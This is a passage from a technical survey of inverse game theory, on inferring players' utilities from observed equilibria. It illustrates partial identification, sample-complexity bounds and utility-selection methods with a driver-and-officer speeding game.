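This equation is all that the data imply about the driver. The true utilities satisfy it, but so do $r=0$ and $c=0$, which describe a driver who is indifferent to everything, and $r=-1$ and $c=4$, which describe a driver who dislikes speeding on an unwatched road and enjoys it in front of an officer. The officer's utilities are just as uncertain. Checking could gain three times as much against a speeding driver as it loses against an obedient one, or it could equally well lose three times as much against the speeding driver as it gains against the obedient one.

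Now suppose a legislature adds a fine of 5 for speeding drivers whom the officer checks, so that $c$ falls by 5. To keep things simple, suppose the analyst somehow knows the officer's true utilities. The predictions for different drivers are:

| Driver before the fine | Gain from speeding after the fine | Predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| $r=1,\ c=-4$ | 1 if the officer rests, −9 if the officer checks | The driver speeds 1/4 of the time, and the officer checks 1/10 of the time |
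| $r=0,\ c=0$ | 0 or −5 | The officer never checks, and the driver speeds at any rate up to 1/4 |
| $r=-1,\ c=4$ | −1 or −1 | The driver never speeds, and the officer never checks |
| $r=-2,\ c=8$ | −2 or 3 | Three equilibria: no speeding and no checks, constant speeding and constant checks, or speeding 1/4 and checks 2/5 of the time |

All four drivers behaved identically before the fine. Depending on the driver, the fine leaves speeding unchanged, ends it, or may lead the driver to speed all the time. The frequency of checks could halve, fall to zero or double. All four drivers' utilities fit the data perfectly, so a perfect fit gives an analyst no reason to trust a forecast based on any one of them.

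Even the first row depends on knowing how the fine affects the officer. If the officer's department keeps the money and the officer values it as much as the driver does, catching a speeder is worth 8 instead of 3, and the driver's equilibrium rate of speeding falls to 1/9.

In the second and fourth rows, the prediction is not unique even though the utilities are known. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, call this a second "layer" of partial identification. Many utilities fit the data, and each of them can allow several outcomes in the changed game. They keep every utility that fits the data and report every prediction that remains possible. They apply this to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve, and ask, for example, how likely it is that no carrier would serve a market if the set of carriers changed. A set of predictions can be useful if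 it is narrow, or if all the predictions in it have the same sign. In the driver's case, the set meets neither condition unless the analyst can rule out some of the drivers.

Most people would rule out the last two drivers immediately, since hardly anyone enjoys speeding only in front of the police. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from knowing about drivers, not from the observed frequencies. It would be much harder to make about two trading programs whose purposes the analyst doesn't know.

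There is also a strategic reason to doubt a driver with $r=-1$. With this driver, the original game has two more equilibria, one in which the driver always speeds and the officer always checks, and one in which the driver always obeys and the officer always rests. The mixed equilibrium is fragile because if the driver speeds slightly more than a quarter of the time, the officer prefers to check, which makes the driver want to speed even more. So it would be surprising to see the two stay at 1/4 and 1/5 for long. This argument seems sound, but it needs an assumption about how players reach an equilibrium and stay there, since the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to favor any of the three.

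### How many utilities remain free

In larger games the observed equilibrium leaves much more open. Suppose each player has $n$ actions and uses all of them. The row player's table has $n^2$ entries. Adding a constant to a column never affects play, so what matters is the $n(n-1)$ differences between entries in the same column. The condition that all $n$ actions have the same expected utility supplies $n-1$ equations. The number of dimensions that remain free is therefore

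$$n(n-1)-(n-1)=(n-1)^2.$$

For $n=2$ this is 1, the driver's unknown $r$. For $n=10$ there are 90 payoff differences and 9 equations, so 81 dimensions remain free for each player. The equations remove only one dimension in every $n$, so the problem gets worse as the game grows. More players also make it worse. With a third player who has ten actions, the row player has 900 payoff differences but still only 9 equations.

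Knowing some of the game's structure helps, but often not enough. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff table describes both players and must satisfy both players' conditions. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count $m+n-2$ linear equations for an $m$ by $n$ table when players choose better actions more often but not always. The count is the same for exact Nash equilibria in which both players use every action. A ten by ten table has 100 entries and 18 equations, which leaves 82 dimensions. One of these is a constant added to the whole table, which does not affect play. The zero-sum assumption therefore leaves 81 dimensions for the two players together instead of 81 for each.

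Liao and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that a small number of parameters determines the whole table. There can be no more parameters than equations, and the equations must be independent. A ten-by-ten table could then have at most 18 unknown parameters. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the game, and the observed equilibrium can't confirm it even when it is true.

The count is higher if the players don't use all their actions. An unused row gives an inequality instead of an equation, which cuts off part of the set without lowering its dimension. If the column player never chooses action $j$, then $y_j=0$ and the entries $A_{ij}$ disappear from every condition, so they are unconstrained. In a *pure* equilibrium, where each player sticks to one action, the analyst learns only that the row player's action is at least as good as the others in the column the other player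 chose.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag, which they can catch only together, and hare, which each can catch alone. In a typical version, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are the two pure equilibria. If the analyst sees both hunt stag, then neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, but the payoffs outside that comparison can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of payoffs that fit. In each cell, the first hunter's payoff comes first.

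| | Both hunt stag | Only the first hunts stag | Only the second hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Second game** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first game, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. The second game also lacks that equilibrium, but it has two new ones in which one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. Freihaut and Ramponi consider this ambiguity worse than the one that arises with a single agent. A single agent's utilities can be degenerate too, but in a game the wrong utilities can introduce strategic behaviour that was absent from the original.

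The analyst often wants to know the payoffs in the unused columns. Suppose an officer checks every day and the driver always obeys. The analyst learns that the driver gains nothing by speeding when the officer checks, so $c\le 0$. Whether the driver would speed if the officer stopped checking depends only on $r$, which can be any number.

### Which ambiguities matter

How much ambiguity in the utilities is tolerable depends on what the analyst will use them for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a paper on inferring a single agent's goals, makes the general point that ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible answers lead to the same outcomes in that use.

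For predicting play in the same game, or in versions of it that leave the utilities alone, two kinds of ambiguity are always harmless: strategic equivalence and scale. Together they give the transformations

$$v_i(a)=\alpha_i\,u_i(a)+h_i(a_{-i}),\qquad \alpha_i>0,$$

which leave every best response unchanged. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, asks whether there are any others. He considers all rules that replace each payoff by some function of that payoff alone, where the function can differ between players and between outcomes. The only rules that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game are the ones above. A particular game can tolerate other changes. For example, making a very bad action even worse usually has no effect. But an analyst who doesn't yet know the game can't rely on such exceptions.

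All drivers with $r>0$ differ only by scale and strategic equivalence, so they have the same best responses. A driver with $r=0$ or $r=-1$ has different best responses. In the two-by-two game, then, only ambiguity about the sign of $r$ is harmful. In the ten-by-ten game, removing scale reduces the 81 free dimensions to 80, and most differences along these 80 will affect the prediction for some change in the game.

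Scale stops being harmless when the change has a fixed size of its own. If $r>0$ and the fine is 5, the driver is indifferent when the officer checks with probability

$$q'=\frac{r}{5(r+1)}.$$

This gives a rate of checks of 1/10 for $r=1$ but 4/25 for $r=4$, and the rate can take any value between 0 and 1/5. The fine has little effect on a driver who cares a lot about getting somewhere fast, so the officer has to keep checking almost as often. The rate of speeding stays at 1/4 for all of these drivers. An analyst who knows only that $r$ is positive can therefore tell the legislature that the fine won't reduce speeding in equilibrium, but can't tell the police how many patrols they will save. Observing how the fine changes the rate of checks would reveal $r$.

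### Why watching for longer does not help

A larger sample would reduce statistical uncertainty but not this ambiguity, because the equation $c=-4r$ already assumes that the analyst knows both strategies exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch likewise note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the goals of a single agent who makes a series of decisions are not identifiable even from perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour.

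In practice, an analyst has to estimate the officer's strategy by counting checks. After 100 days, the estimated probability of a check will typically be between 0.16 and 0.24, within one standard deviation of the truth. The analyst would then place $c$ between $-5.3r$ and $-3.2r$. After 10,000 days, or 27 years, the range narrows to between $-4.1r$ and $-3.9r$. On a graph of $r$ against $c$, the utilities that fit form a straight line through the origin. More data make the estimate of the line's slope more accurate, but they can't show which point on the line represents the driver's actual utilities.

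An analyst might accept this and try to learn only the line, or in a larger game the whole set of utilities that fit. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how much data this requires. They call this set the *feasible payoff set* and argue for recovering all of it, so that the analyst can wait to choose particular utilities until their purpose is known. In their model, two players have $n$ actions each. In every round, they draw their actions independently from $x$ and $y$, which stay fixed, and the analyst sees only the actions. All utilities are between −1 and 1.

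The analyst's answer is a set, so Barbara and colleagues use the *Hausdorff distance* to measure how far it is from the true set. Two sets are within $\epsilon$ of each other if every point in either one is within $\epsilon$ of some point in the other. Each point is a table of utilities, and the distance between two tables is the largest difference between corresponding entries. The analyst can't simply return the entire space of utilities, because most of its points would be far from the true set. For a chosen error rate $\delta$, the method must come within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the players' strategies are.

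### Actions that players rarely take

For exact Nash equilibria, no method can do this. Barbara and colleagues prove it with a game in which one player has two actions and the other always does the same thing. In a version with the driver and the officer, there are two roads that the officer never checks. The driver never speeds on the first road and speeds on the second with a tiny probability $\pi$, say one day in 10,000.

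On the first road, the analyst can conclude only that speeding is no better than obeying, and it could be much worse. On the second road, the driver uses both actions, so they must be equally good. The two sets of utilities are far apart. A driver who gets −1 from speeding and 1 from obeying fits the first road, while the nearest utilities that fit the second are 0 and 0, a distance of 1. But the data from the two roads look almost the same. After 1,000 days, there is a 90% chance that the driver on the second road hasn't sped at all.

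To be right on both roads, the analyst has to watch the first one long enough to rule out the second. Barbara and colleagues show that for any accuracy $\epsilon<1$, the expected number of rounds is at least

$$\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(4\delta)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\pi)\bigr)}.$$

With a 1% error rate, this is about 32,000 days if the driver on the second road speeds one day in 10,000, and about 3.2 million days if the driver speeds one day in a million. The method has to work for every $\pi$, however small, so no finite number of days is enough. The same holds for zero-sum games.

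The problem arises because the equilibrium conditions distinguish sharply between $x_i=0$ and $x_i>0$. An action the player takes even once in a million rounds must be as good as any other, while an action the player never takes can be terrible. This is too literal a reading of real behaviour. If a driver speeds once in thirty years, a lapse of attention is a more likely explanation than perfect indifference between speeding and not speeding. The impossibility result is therefore at least as much an argument against treating play as an exact equilibrium as it is a limit on what data can show.

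Learning becomes possible if every action that a player uses has at least some known minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds required is then

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\bigr)}+\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the time it takes to see every action in the supports at least once. In the driver and officer game this is quick. The rarest action is checking, and after 24 days the probability that the officer has never checked is about 0.5%. The second term is the time it takes to estimate the frequencies accurately. It grows in proportion to the number of actions, and halving the allowed error quadruples it. A very simple method does this well by counting how often each player takes each action and returning all the utilities for which these frequencies would be an equilibrium. No method can do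 better in the worst case.

The proof that this works also shows which observations matter for which player. Suppose the analyst has identified the supports correctly but has slightly wrong frequencies. In a table that fits the true strategies, the actions in the row player's support may no longer have exactly equal expected utility against the column player's estimated strategy. Barbara and colleagues lower the payoffs of the better actions in the support until they match the worst one, lower those of the unused actions enough to keep them unattractive, and shrink the whole table slightly so that it stays between −1 and 1. The new table fits the estimated strategies, and no entry moves by more than four times the total error in the column player's frequencies. Errors in the row player's own frequencies don't matter as long as the support is right. So to learn the driver's line accurately,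 the analyst has to count the officer's checks carefully, but needs to know only that the driver sometimes speeds and sometimes obeys.

The weak point is that the analyst has to know the minimum probability in advance, because a finite record can't rule out a rarer action that hasn't appeared yet. This assumption is plausible for a driver with two options, but less so for a player with thousands.

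### Approximate equilibria

Another way to remove the sharp distinction is to let the players make small mistakes. In an *$\alpha$-approximate* Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating alone. Consider again the road where the officer never checks, and let $g$ be the driver's gain from speeding. A driver who never speeds now satisfies $g\le\alpha$. A driver who speeds with probability $\pi$ satisfies

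$$-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}\ \le\ g\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\pi=0.05$, the lower limit is −4. Since utilities between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, this limit excludes nothing. The upper limit is 0.21 instead of 0.2, so nearly the same utilities fit both drivers. The analyst no longer has to conclude from one rare lapse that the driver is indifferent. Barbara and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough without any minimum probability.

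The cost is that a small $\alpha$ requires a lot of data. The number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\alpha},$$

and the simple counting method achieves this when $\epsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 thus multiplies the data requirement by ten.

The same road example shows why. With $\alpha=0.1$, a driver who speeds on 5% of days could dislike speeding by as much as 2, the largest possible difference, while one who speeds on 6.5% of days could dislike it by at most 1.54. The analyst must therefore tell 5% from 6.5% to get the set right. With $\alpha=0.01$, the same two limits apply to drivers who speed on 0.5% and 0.65% of days, and telling them apart takes about ten times as many days. A cruder proof would give a requirement that grows with $1/\alpha^2$. Barbara and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that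 players in an approximate equilibrium can only rarely take actions that are much worse for them than an alternative, and that the observed frequency of rare events varies little from one sample to the next.

An analyst who believes that the players are in an exact equilibrium can also use this version, because the approximate set is learnable and always contains the true utilities.

However, the approximate set is larger. In the original driver and officer game, where the officer checks a fifth of the time, speeding gains the driver $(4r+c)/5$ on average. If this is positive, the driver loses out on the three quarters of days spent obeying, and if it is negative, on the quarter of days spent speeding. The driver's utilities therefore fit if

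$$-20\,\alpha\ \le\ 4r+c\ \le\ \tfrac{20}{3}\,\alpha.$$

The line has become a strip, and $r$ can still be any number. With $\alpha=0.1$, a driver who gains 1 from speeding past a resting officer could lose anything from 3.3 to 6 by speeding past one who checks. The analyst also has to choose $\alpha$, since the players' actions don't reveal how large their mistakes are.

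## Algorithms that pick utilities from the feasible set

Barbara and colleagues recover the whole feasible payoff set, so they don't have to choose among its members. Most algorithms return a single answer, because a forecast or a simulation needs one. When many utilities fit the data equally well, the choice between them has to rest on something else. *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps* (2026), a paper on a neighbouring inverse problem, lists the usual ways of choosing as "normalization, hypothesis class, or regularization". A normalisation fixes something the data leave open, such as the scale. A hypothesis class limits which utilities the analyst considers, and regularisation favours some answers over others, for example small or simple ones.

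In the driver and officer game, the data restrict the driver's utilities to the line $c=-4r$, where $r$ is the driver's gain from speeding when the officer rests and $c$ is the gain when the officer checks. A method that returns a single pair $(r,c)$ uses some rule to pick a point on this line.

### A small linear program for a large game

In a large game, it is hard even to write the utilities down. If 20 drivers each choose between a short road and a long one, there are about a million combinations of choices, and a driver could value every one of them differently. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study *succinct games*, in which a few parameters determine all of a player's utilities. They write these as

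$$u_i = O_i\,v_i.$$

The vector $v_i$ lists how much player $i$ values each of a small number of basic outcomes. The *outcome matrix* $O_i$ has a row for every combination of actions and a column for every basic outcome, with a 1 where the combination produces the outcome and a 0 elsewhere. A player's utility is the sum of the values of the outcomes that occur.

For the 20 drivers, a basic outcome could be "I am on the short road with seven cars". There are two roads and 20 possible numbers of cars, so each driver has 40 parameters instead of a million utilities. *Graphical games*, in which a player's utility depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours in a network, also have this form. If each player has two actions and three neighbours, each has 16 parameters, however many players there are.

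The analyst knows the outcome matrix and the equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the utilities, so they are also linear in the parameters. If the players choose independently, a player who uses action $a$ must satisfy

$$\sum_o v_i(o)\,\bigl[\Pr(o\mid a)-\Pr(o\mid a')\bigr]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every alternative $a'$, where $\Pr(o\mid a)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ occurs when player $i$ chooses $a$. The difficulty is that each of these probabilities is a sum over all combinations of the other players' actions. A game has the *equilibrium summation property* if a computer can nevertheless calculate them in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game's description.

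The road game has this property. The analyst needs the probability that exactly $L$ of the other drivers take the short road, and can find it by adding the drivers one at a time. If driver $m$ takes the short road with probability $b_m$, then

$$P_m(L)=(1-b_m)\,P_{m-1}(L)+b_m\,P_{m-1}(L-1).$$

This takes about 200 steps instead of a sum over half a million combinations. For a correlated equilibrium, Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume the analyst can write it as a mixture of a manageable number of independent distributions. They repeat the calculation for each one and add the results. The result is a small linear program with one unknown per parameter and one inequality per pair of actions.

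So finding utilities for a given Nash equilibrium is easy, even in games where finding the equilibrium is hard. But in the road game, at most two inequalities constrain each driver's 40 parameters. The assumed structure alone reduces the unknowns from a million to 40, and the data do very little to narrow down the values of those 40.

### When the structure is unknown too

Kuleshov and Schrijvers also ask whether the analyst could infer the structure. Suppose the same players play several games, each with a list of candidate structures. The analyst must find one set of parameters, and one structure per game, that together explain all the observed equilibria. To exclude trivial answers, they require that each player's own action matters to that player in at least one situation. With this requirement, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a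 large class of problems that have no known fast method.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into an inference problem. The puzzle is to assign True or False to variables so that every clause in a list is true, such as "x or y or not z". Each variable becomes a player who can choose True or False, and each clause becomes a game. In the game for this clause, x and y choose True and z chooses False. One of the three is linked to an extra player who has only one action, but the analyst doesn't know which. The observed play in the remaining games implies that every variable's player is indifferent when unlinked, so a player must have a strict preference when linked. If the analyst links x in one game where x chooses True and in another where x chooses False, no single preference explains both. Finding links that explain all the play therefore means picking a part of each clause to make true,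 with no contradictions between the picks, which solves the puzzle.

The same problem is easy if the analyst knows the links. If there is one game and three plausible networks, the analyst can try all three. But 30 games with three candidate networks each allow about 200 trillion combinations, which is too many to try.

### Utilities that sum to one

Utilities of zero always fit, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to 1. The driver and officer game is a small graphical game, in which the driver's parameters are simply the four utilities. All three drivers below satisfy the requirement and fit the data:

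| | Speed, Rest | Speed, Check | Obey, Rest | Obey, Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True preferences** | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Indifferent** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Opposite preferences** | −3/2 | 7/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The first row gives the original driver's utilities with 1 added to each, which doesn't affect play. Similarly, the driver who gets 0 from everything is recovered as one who gets 1/4 from everything.

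Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that constant utilities fit the observed play in graphical games. To avoid them, they suggest requiring the parameters to be non-negative and choosing those with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But entropy is highest when all the parameters are equal, so this rule selects the constant utilities it was meant to avoid. They also suggest minimising the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero. But if the parameters are non-negative and sum to 1, their absolute values also sum to 1, so every choice of parameters satisfies this rule equally well.

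Requiring that the driver's own action matters somewhere would remove the second row but leave the third. Setting $r=1$ would remove both. This fixes the scale, but it also assumes that the driver likes speeding on an unwatched road, which the data don't show.

### Choosing a prediction by entropy

Waugh and colleagues apply entropy to the predicted behaviour instead of the utilities. In their model, each outcome has known features, such as travel time and fuel use, and a player's utility is a weighted sum of them. The analyst doesn't know the weights $w$. Let $\tilde\sigma$ be the observed joint distribution of actions and $\hat\sigma$ the predicted one. The *regret* of a distribution is the most that a player could gain on average by changing actions according to some fixed rule, such as taking the highway whenever they would have taken the back road. Waugh and colleagues accept a prediction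 only if

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\sigma,w)\ \le\ \text{Regret}(\tilde\sigma,w)\qquad\text{for every } w.$$

Whatever the players want, they then look at least as rational in the prediction as in their actual behaviour. These infinitely many conditions, one for each set of utilities the players might have, reduce to a finite list of linear ones. Many distributions usually satisfy the list, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. This is a good choice if the goal is prediction, because it has the smallest worst-case *log loss* of all the distributions that satisfy the list. Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens.

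Solving the optimisation problem also produces a set of multipliers, and the utilities come from these as a by-product. Waugh and colleagues interpret the multipliers as utility weights because an outcome's predicted probability falls exponentially with its regret under those weights. They average the multipliers to get a single estimate of $w$. When they allow small violations of the conditions, they must also set a constant that limits the size of the weights, and setting it too low excludes the true weights.

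The effect of the entropy rule depends on the features. If every cell of the driver and officer table has its own weight, the regret conditions already force the prediction to equal the observed frequencies, so the rule changes nothing. The method is more useful with few features and little data. In a simulated rush hour, seven drivers chose among four routes, which gives over 16,000 possible outcomes, and four features determined their utilities. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting outcomes became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

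### The middle of the feasible set

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the utility parameters directly. They object that an earlier method picks one of the parameter vectors that fit "without following a guiding principle". Their players choose quantities or prices, and the analyst sees the equilibrium under various outside conditions $s$, such as the state of the economy. If each player's utility has a single peak in their own action, observed actions $\hat x$ are an equilibrium when they satisfy the *variational inequality*

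$$\sum_i \nabla_{x_i}U_i(\hat x,s;\theta_i)\cdot(x_i-\hat x_i)\ \le\ 0\qquad\text{for all feasible } x.$$

Here $\nabla_{x_i}U_i$ is the slope of player $i$'s utility in their own action, and $\theta_i$ contains the player's parameters. The inequality means that each player's utility does not slope upward in any feasible direction of their own action. If the utilities are linear in the parameters, the parameters that fit form a cone, since the inequality still holds when they are all multiplied by the same positive number. The *incentre* is the direction inside the cone with the largest angle to the nearest edge. It therefore stays inside the cone under larger shifts in the edges than any other direction, which makes it a sensible choice when the data may contain errors.

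The incentre is still a choice, and it depends on the units. For the earlier buyer, a unit of bread is worth between one and two units of cheese. On a graph with the value of cheese on one axis and the value of bread on the other, the edges of the cone run through (1, 1) and (1, 2). The incentre bisects the angle between them, which makes bread worth 1.39 times as much as cheese. If the analyst measures bread in half-units, the edges run through (1, ½) and (1, 1), and the incentre makes a full unit of bread worth 1.44 times as much as cheese. If a full unit of bread costs 1.4 times as much as a unit of cheese, an analyst using full units predicts that the buyer will take cheese first, while an analyst using half-units predicts bread, although both have the same data and use the same rule.

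When actions are continuous, the inequality contains infinitely many conditions. Cui and colleagues replace them with a loss function that penalises the worst violation, and minimise it with a gradient method. This also works when no parameters fit the data exactly. They tested the method on 50 random games of price competition between two firms and 50 of quantity competition between three, with 500 observed equilibria in each game. In the price games, the average distance between the estimated and true parameters (after rescaling) was 0.663, compared with 0.979 for the best rival method. In the quantity games, it was 0.562 compared with 1.089, and the average error in predicted quantities was 1.245 compared with 3.203. They also tested it on a 76-link model of the Sioux Falls road network, but the rival methods could not handle this model, so the only comparison was with random parameters.

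These figures come from the version of the method that also uses prior knowledge and requires the game to be *monotone*, a condition that in its strict form allows at most one equilibrium. The version without this requirement also outperformed the competing methods, but by a smaller margin.

The errors in the price games are large for 500 observations without noise, and the form of the game explains why. Firm 1 earns

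$$x_1\,(\theta_{11}x_1+\theta_{12}x_2+\theta_{13}s+\theta_{14}),$$

its price times its demand, so in equilibrium

$$2\theta_{11}x_1+\theta_{12}x_2+\theta_{13}s+\theta_{14}=0.$$

Unless a price hits a limit, both equilibrium prices are linear functions of $s$, so all 500 observations lie on a single line and provide only two independent equations for the firm's four parameters. The rule and the prior knowledge determine the rest, so a lower error shows mainly that these two suited the way the researchers generated the test games.

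### Minimising the gain from deviating

Goktas and colleagues start from the definition of Nash equilibrium. Given the observed strategies $x^\dagger$, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_y\ \sum_i\bigl[u_i(y_i,x^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x^\dagger;\theta)\bigr].$$

They describe this as a contest between a "stabilizer", who picks parameters $\theta$ to make the observed play look stable, and a "destabilizer", who looks for a profitable deviation $y_i$ for each player. The inner maximum is the *exploitability* of the observed play, the total the players could gain by each deviating alone. If any parameters make the observed play an equilibrium, the solutions are exactly those with zero exploitability.

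The algorithm uses slopes to adjust $\theta$ and $y$ in small steps. It needs an *exact first-order oracle*, a routine that returns every player's payoff and its slope for any strategies and trial parameters. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy and the gains from deviating are convex in the parameters, reaching an exploitability of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. In games that unfold over time with random events, an exact oracle is usually unavailable, so Goktas and colleagues use a *stochastic oracle*, a simulator that generates random histories of play and their slopes. The guaranteed number of steps is then still polynomial, but it grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error multiplies it by about a thousand, and the guarantee offers little practical reassurance.

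The formula describes all the parameters that fit, but a run of the algorithm returns only one. Which one can depend on where the run starts. In the driver and officer game, a driver who changes the probability of speeding from 1/4 to $y$ gains

$$\left(y-\tfrac14\right)\frac{4r+c}{5}.$$

For any $y$, each step changes $r$ by four times as much as it changes $c$. A run that starts at $r=1$ and $c=0$ approaches $r=1/17$ and $c=-4/17$, which are the true preferences on a smaller scale. A run that starts at $r=0$ and $c=1$ approaches $r=-4/17$ and $c=16/17$. The starting point alone therefore determines whether the driver appears to like or dislike speeding on an unwatched road.

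Goktas and colleagues tested how often their algorithm finds the true parameters in simulated markets, using 500 markets of each type. When buyers had linear utilities and only their budgets were unknown, it always found them. When the buyers' valuations of the goods were also unknown, it found the true parameters in only 12% of markets. Average exploitability was still only 0.0119, meaning that the observed play was close to an equilibrium under the estimated parameters, even though these were usually wrong. With buyers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, the algorithm succeeded in 99.6% of markets, so its success depends heavily on the form of the utilities.

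Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, use the same total gain for noisy data. They average it over all the observations and call it the *suboptimality loss*, $\ell_{\text{sub}}$. They compare it with two other measures of how badly a set of parameters fits. The *predictability loss*, $\ell_{\text{pred}}$, is the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium under those parameters. It measures what a forecaster cares about, but minimising it is usually impractical because every trial requires solving for an equilibrium. The *variational inequality loss*, $\ell_{\text{VI}}$, is the largest value of the left-hand side of the variational inequality. It is easy to compute but sensitive to noise. Under certain conditions,

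$$\left(\mu-\tfrac L2\right)\ell_{\text{pred}}\ \le\ \ell_{\text{sub}}\ \le\ \ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives push play towards a single equilibrium, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of a player's utility can change with their own action. If $\mu$ exceeds $L/2$, a small suboptimality loss guarantees a small prediction error. Otherwise the lower bound is uninformative.

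An example with one firm shows where the upper bound comes from. Suppose that under some trial parameters the firm's profit from producing $x$ is $4x-x^2$, that it can produce between 0 and 4, and that the analyst sees it produce 1.5. The best quantity is 2, so the predictability loss is $0.5^2=0.25$. Moving to 2 would raise profit from 3.75 to 4, so the suboptimality loss is also 0.25. The slope of profit at 1.5 is 1. The variational inequality loss is $1\times(4-1.5)=2.5$ because it extends this slope all the way to 4, even though profit flattens out at 2 and then falls.

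Feik and colleagues simulated 50 games in which 20 firms choose how much to sell in seven markets. They fitted each game on 20 observations with added noise and predicted the equilibria in 50 new contexts. With almost no noise, the variational inequality and suboptimality methods both predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the prediction error of the variational inequality method rose sharply, while that of the suboptimality method grew gradually. With a lot of noise, more training data made the variational inequality method worse. It can reduce its loss by choosing parameters under which the firms' incentives barely respond to anything. This solution resembles the zero solution, but a normalisation doesn't exclude it.

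The advantage disappears when utilities are linear in a player's own action, because the two losses are then equal. The driver and officer game is one such case, since expected utility is linear in a player's own mixed strategy. The suboptimality loss also does not determine which utilities are true. Feik and colleagues note that a model with wrong parameters can still predict perfectly, and they regard prediction as the natural measure of success.

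### Is a good prediction enough?

This defence is reasonable for predicting play in the observed game, just as one can forecast next month's speeding without knowing drivers' utilities. Goktas and colleagues forecast Spanish electricity prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard time-series method. Their model assumes that consumers have linear utilities, but the forecasts are useful whether or not that is true.

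Accuracy depends on the method as well as the data. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, simulated pairs of drivers at a crossing who followed private signals to go or wait. They fitted the same data with two methods that assume a correlated equilibrium. The first only requires the observed frequencies to satisfy the equilibrium conditions, and its model predicted 41.8% of actions correctly. The second chooses the utilities and equilibrium that make the observations most likely, and its model predicted 86.4% correctly.

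The defence can fail once the game changes, as it did with the speeding fine, even if the analyst has seen equilibria under many different conditions. Suppose the two firms that set prices face demands of $-x_1+x_2+s$ and $-x_2+x_1+s$. Firm 1's best price is then $(x_2+s)/2$, and in equilibrium both firms charge $s$. Now suppose each firm's demand is $2s$ minus its own price. The other firm's price no longer matters, but each firm's best price is still $s$. Both models predict the equilibrium prices perfectly for every value of $s$, so observing more values doesn't help the analyst tell them apart.

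Then a regulator caps firm 2's price at 3 when $s=6$. In the first model, firm 1 responds by lowering its price to 4.5. In the second, it keeps charging 6. Prior knowledge of the kind that Cui and colleagues use narrows this down only slightly. Suppose the analyst knows that a higher price at one firm raises demand at the other, sets the size of this effect to 1, treats the firms as identical and requires the game to be strictly monotone. The demand functions that fit are then

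$$-t\,x_1+x_2+(2t-1)\,s,\qquad t>\tfrac12,$$

and firm 1's predicted price under the cap is $6-3/(2t)$. This can be anything between 3 and 6. A selection rule would return one value of $t$ and a precise forecast, but the precision would come from the rule.

The best evidence on the other side is from Waugh and colleagues, who used weights from their rush-hour game to predict play in four changed versions of it. A lower log loss is better:

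| Change | Maximum-entropy method | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| **New highway** | 3.093 | 4.177 |
| **Extra driver** | 3.477 | 4.060 |
| **Fuel shortage** | 3.137 | 3.498 |
| **Roadworks** | 2.965 | 3.345 |

These predictions are good, since guessing at random would score about 6.8 and knowing the true behaviour about 2.7. They rest on the assumption that weights which give low regret in the old game also do so in the new one, an assumption that Waugh and colleagues acknowledge "is not guaranteed to hold". The simulation also favoured the method by giving it the same features that had generated the drivers' utilities. An analyst who had left out fuel use could still have predicted the original traffic well if fuel use and travel time were usually correlated, but could not have predicted the effect of a fuel shortage.

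## When observed choices can refute Nash equilibrium

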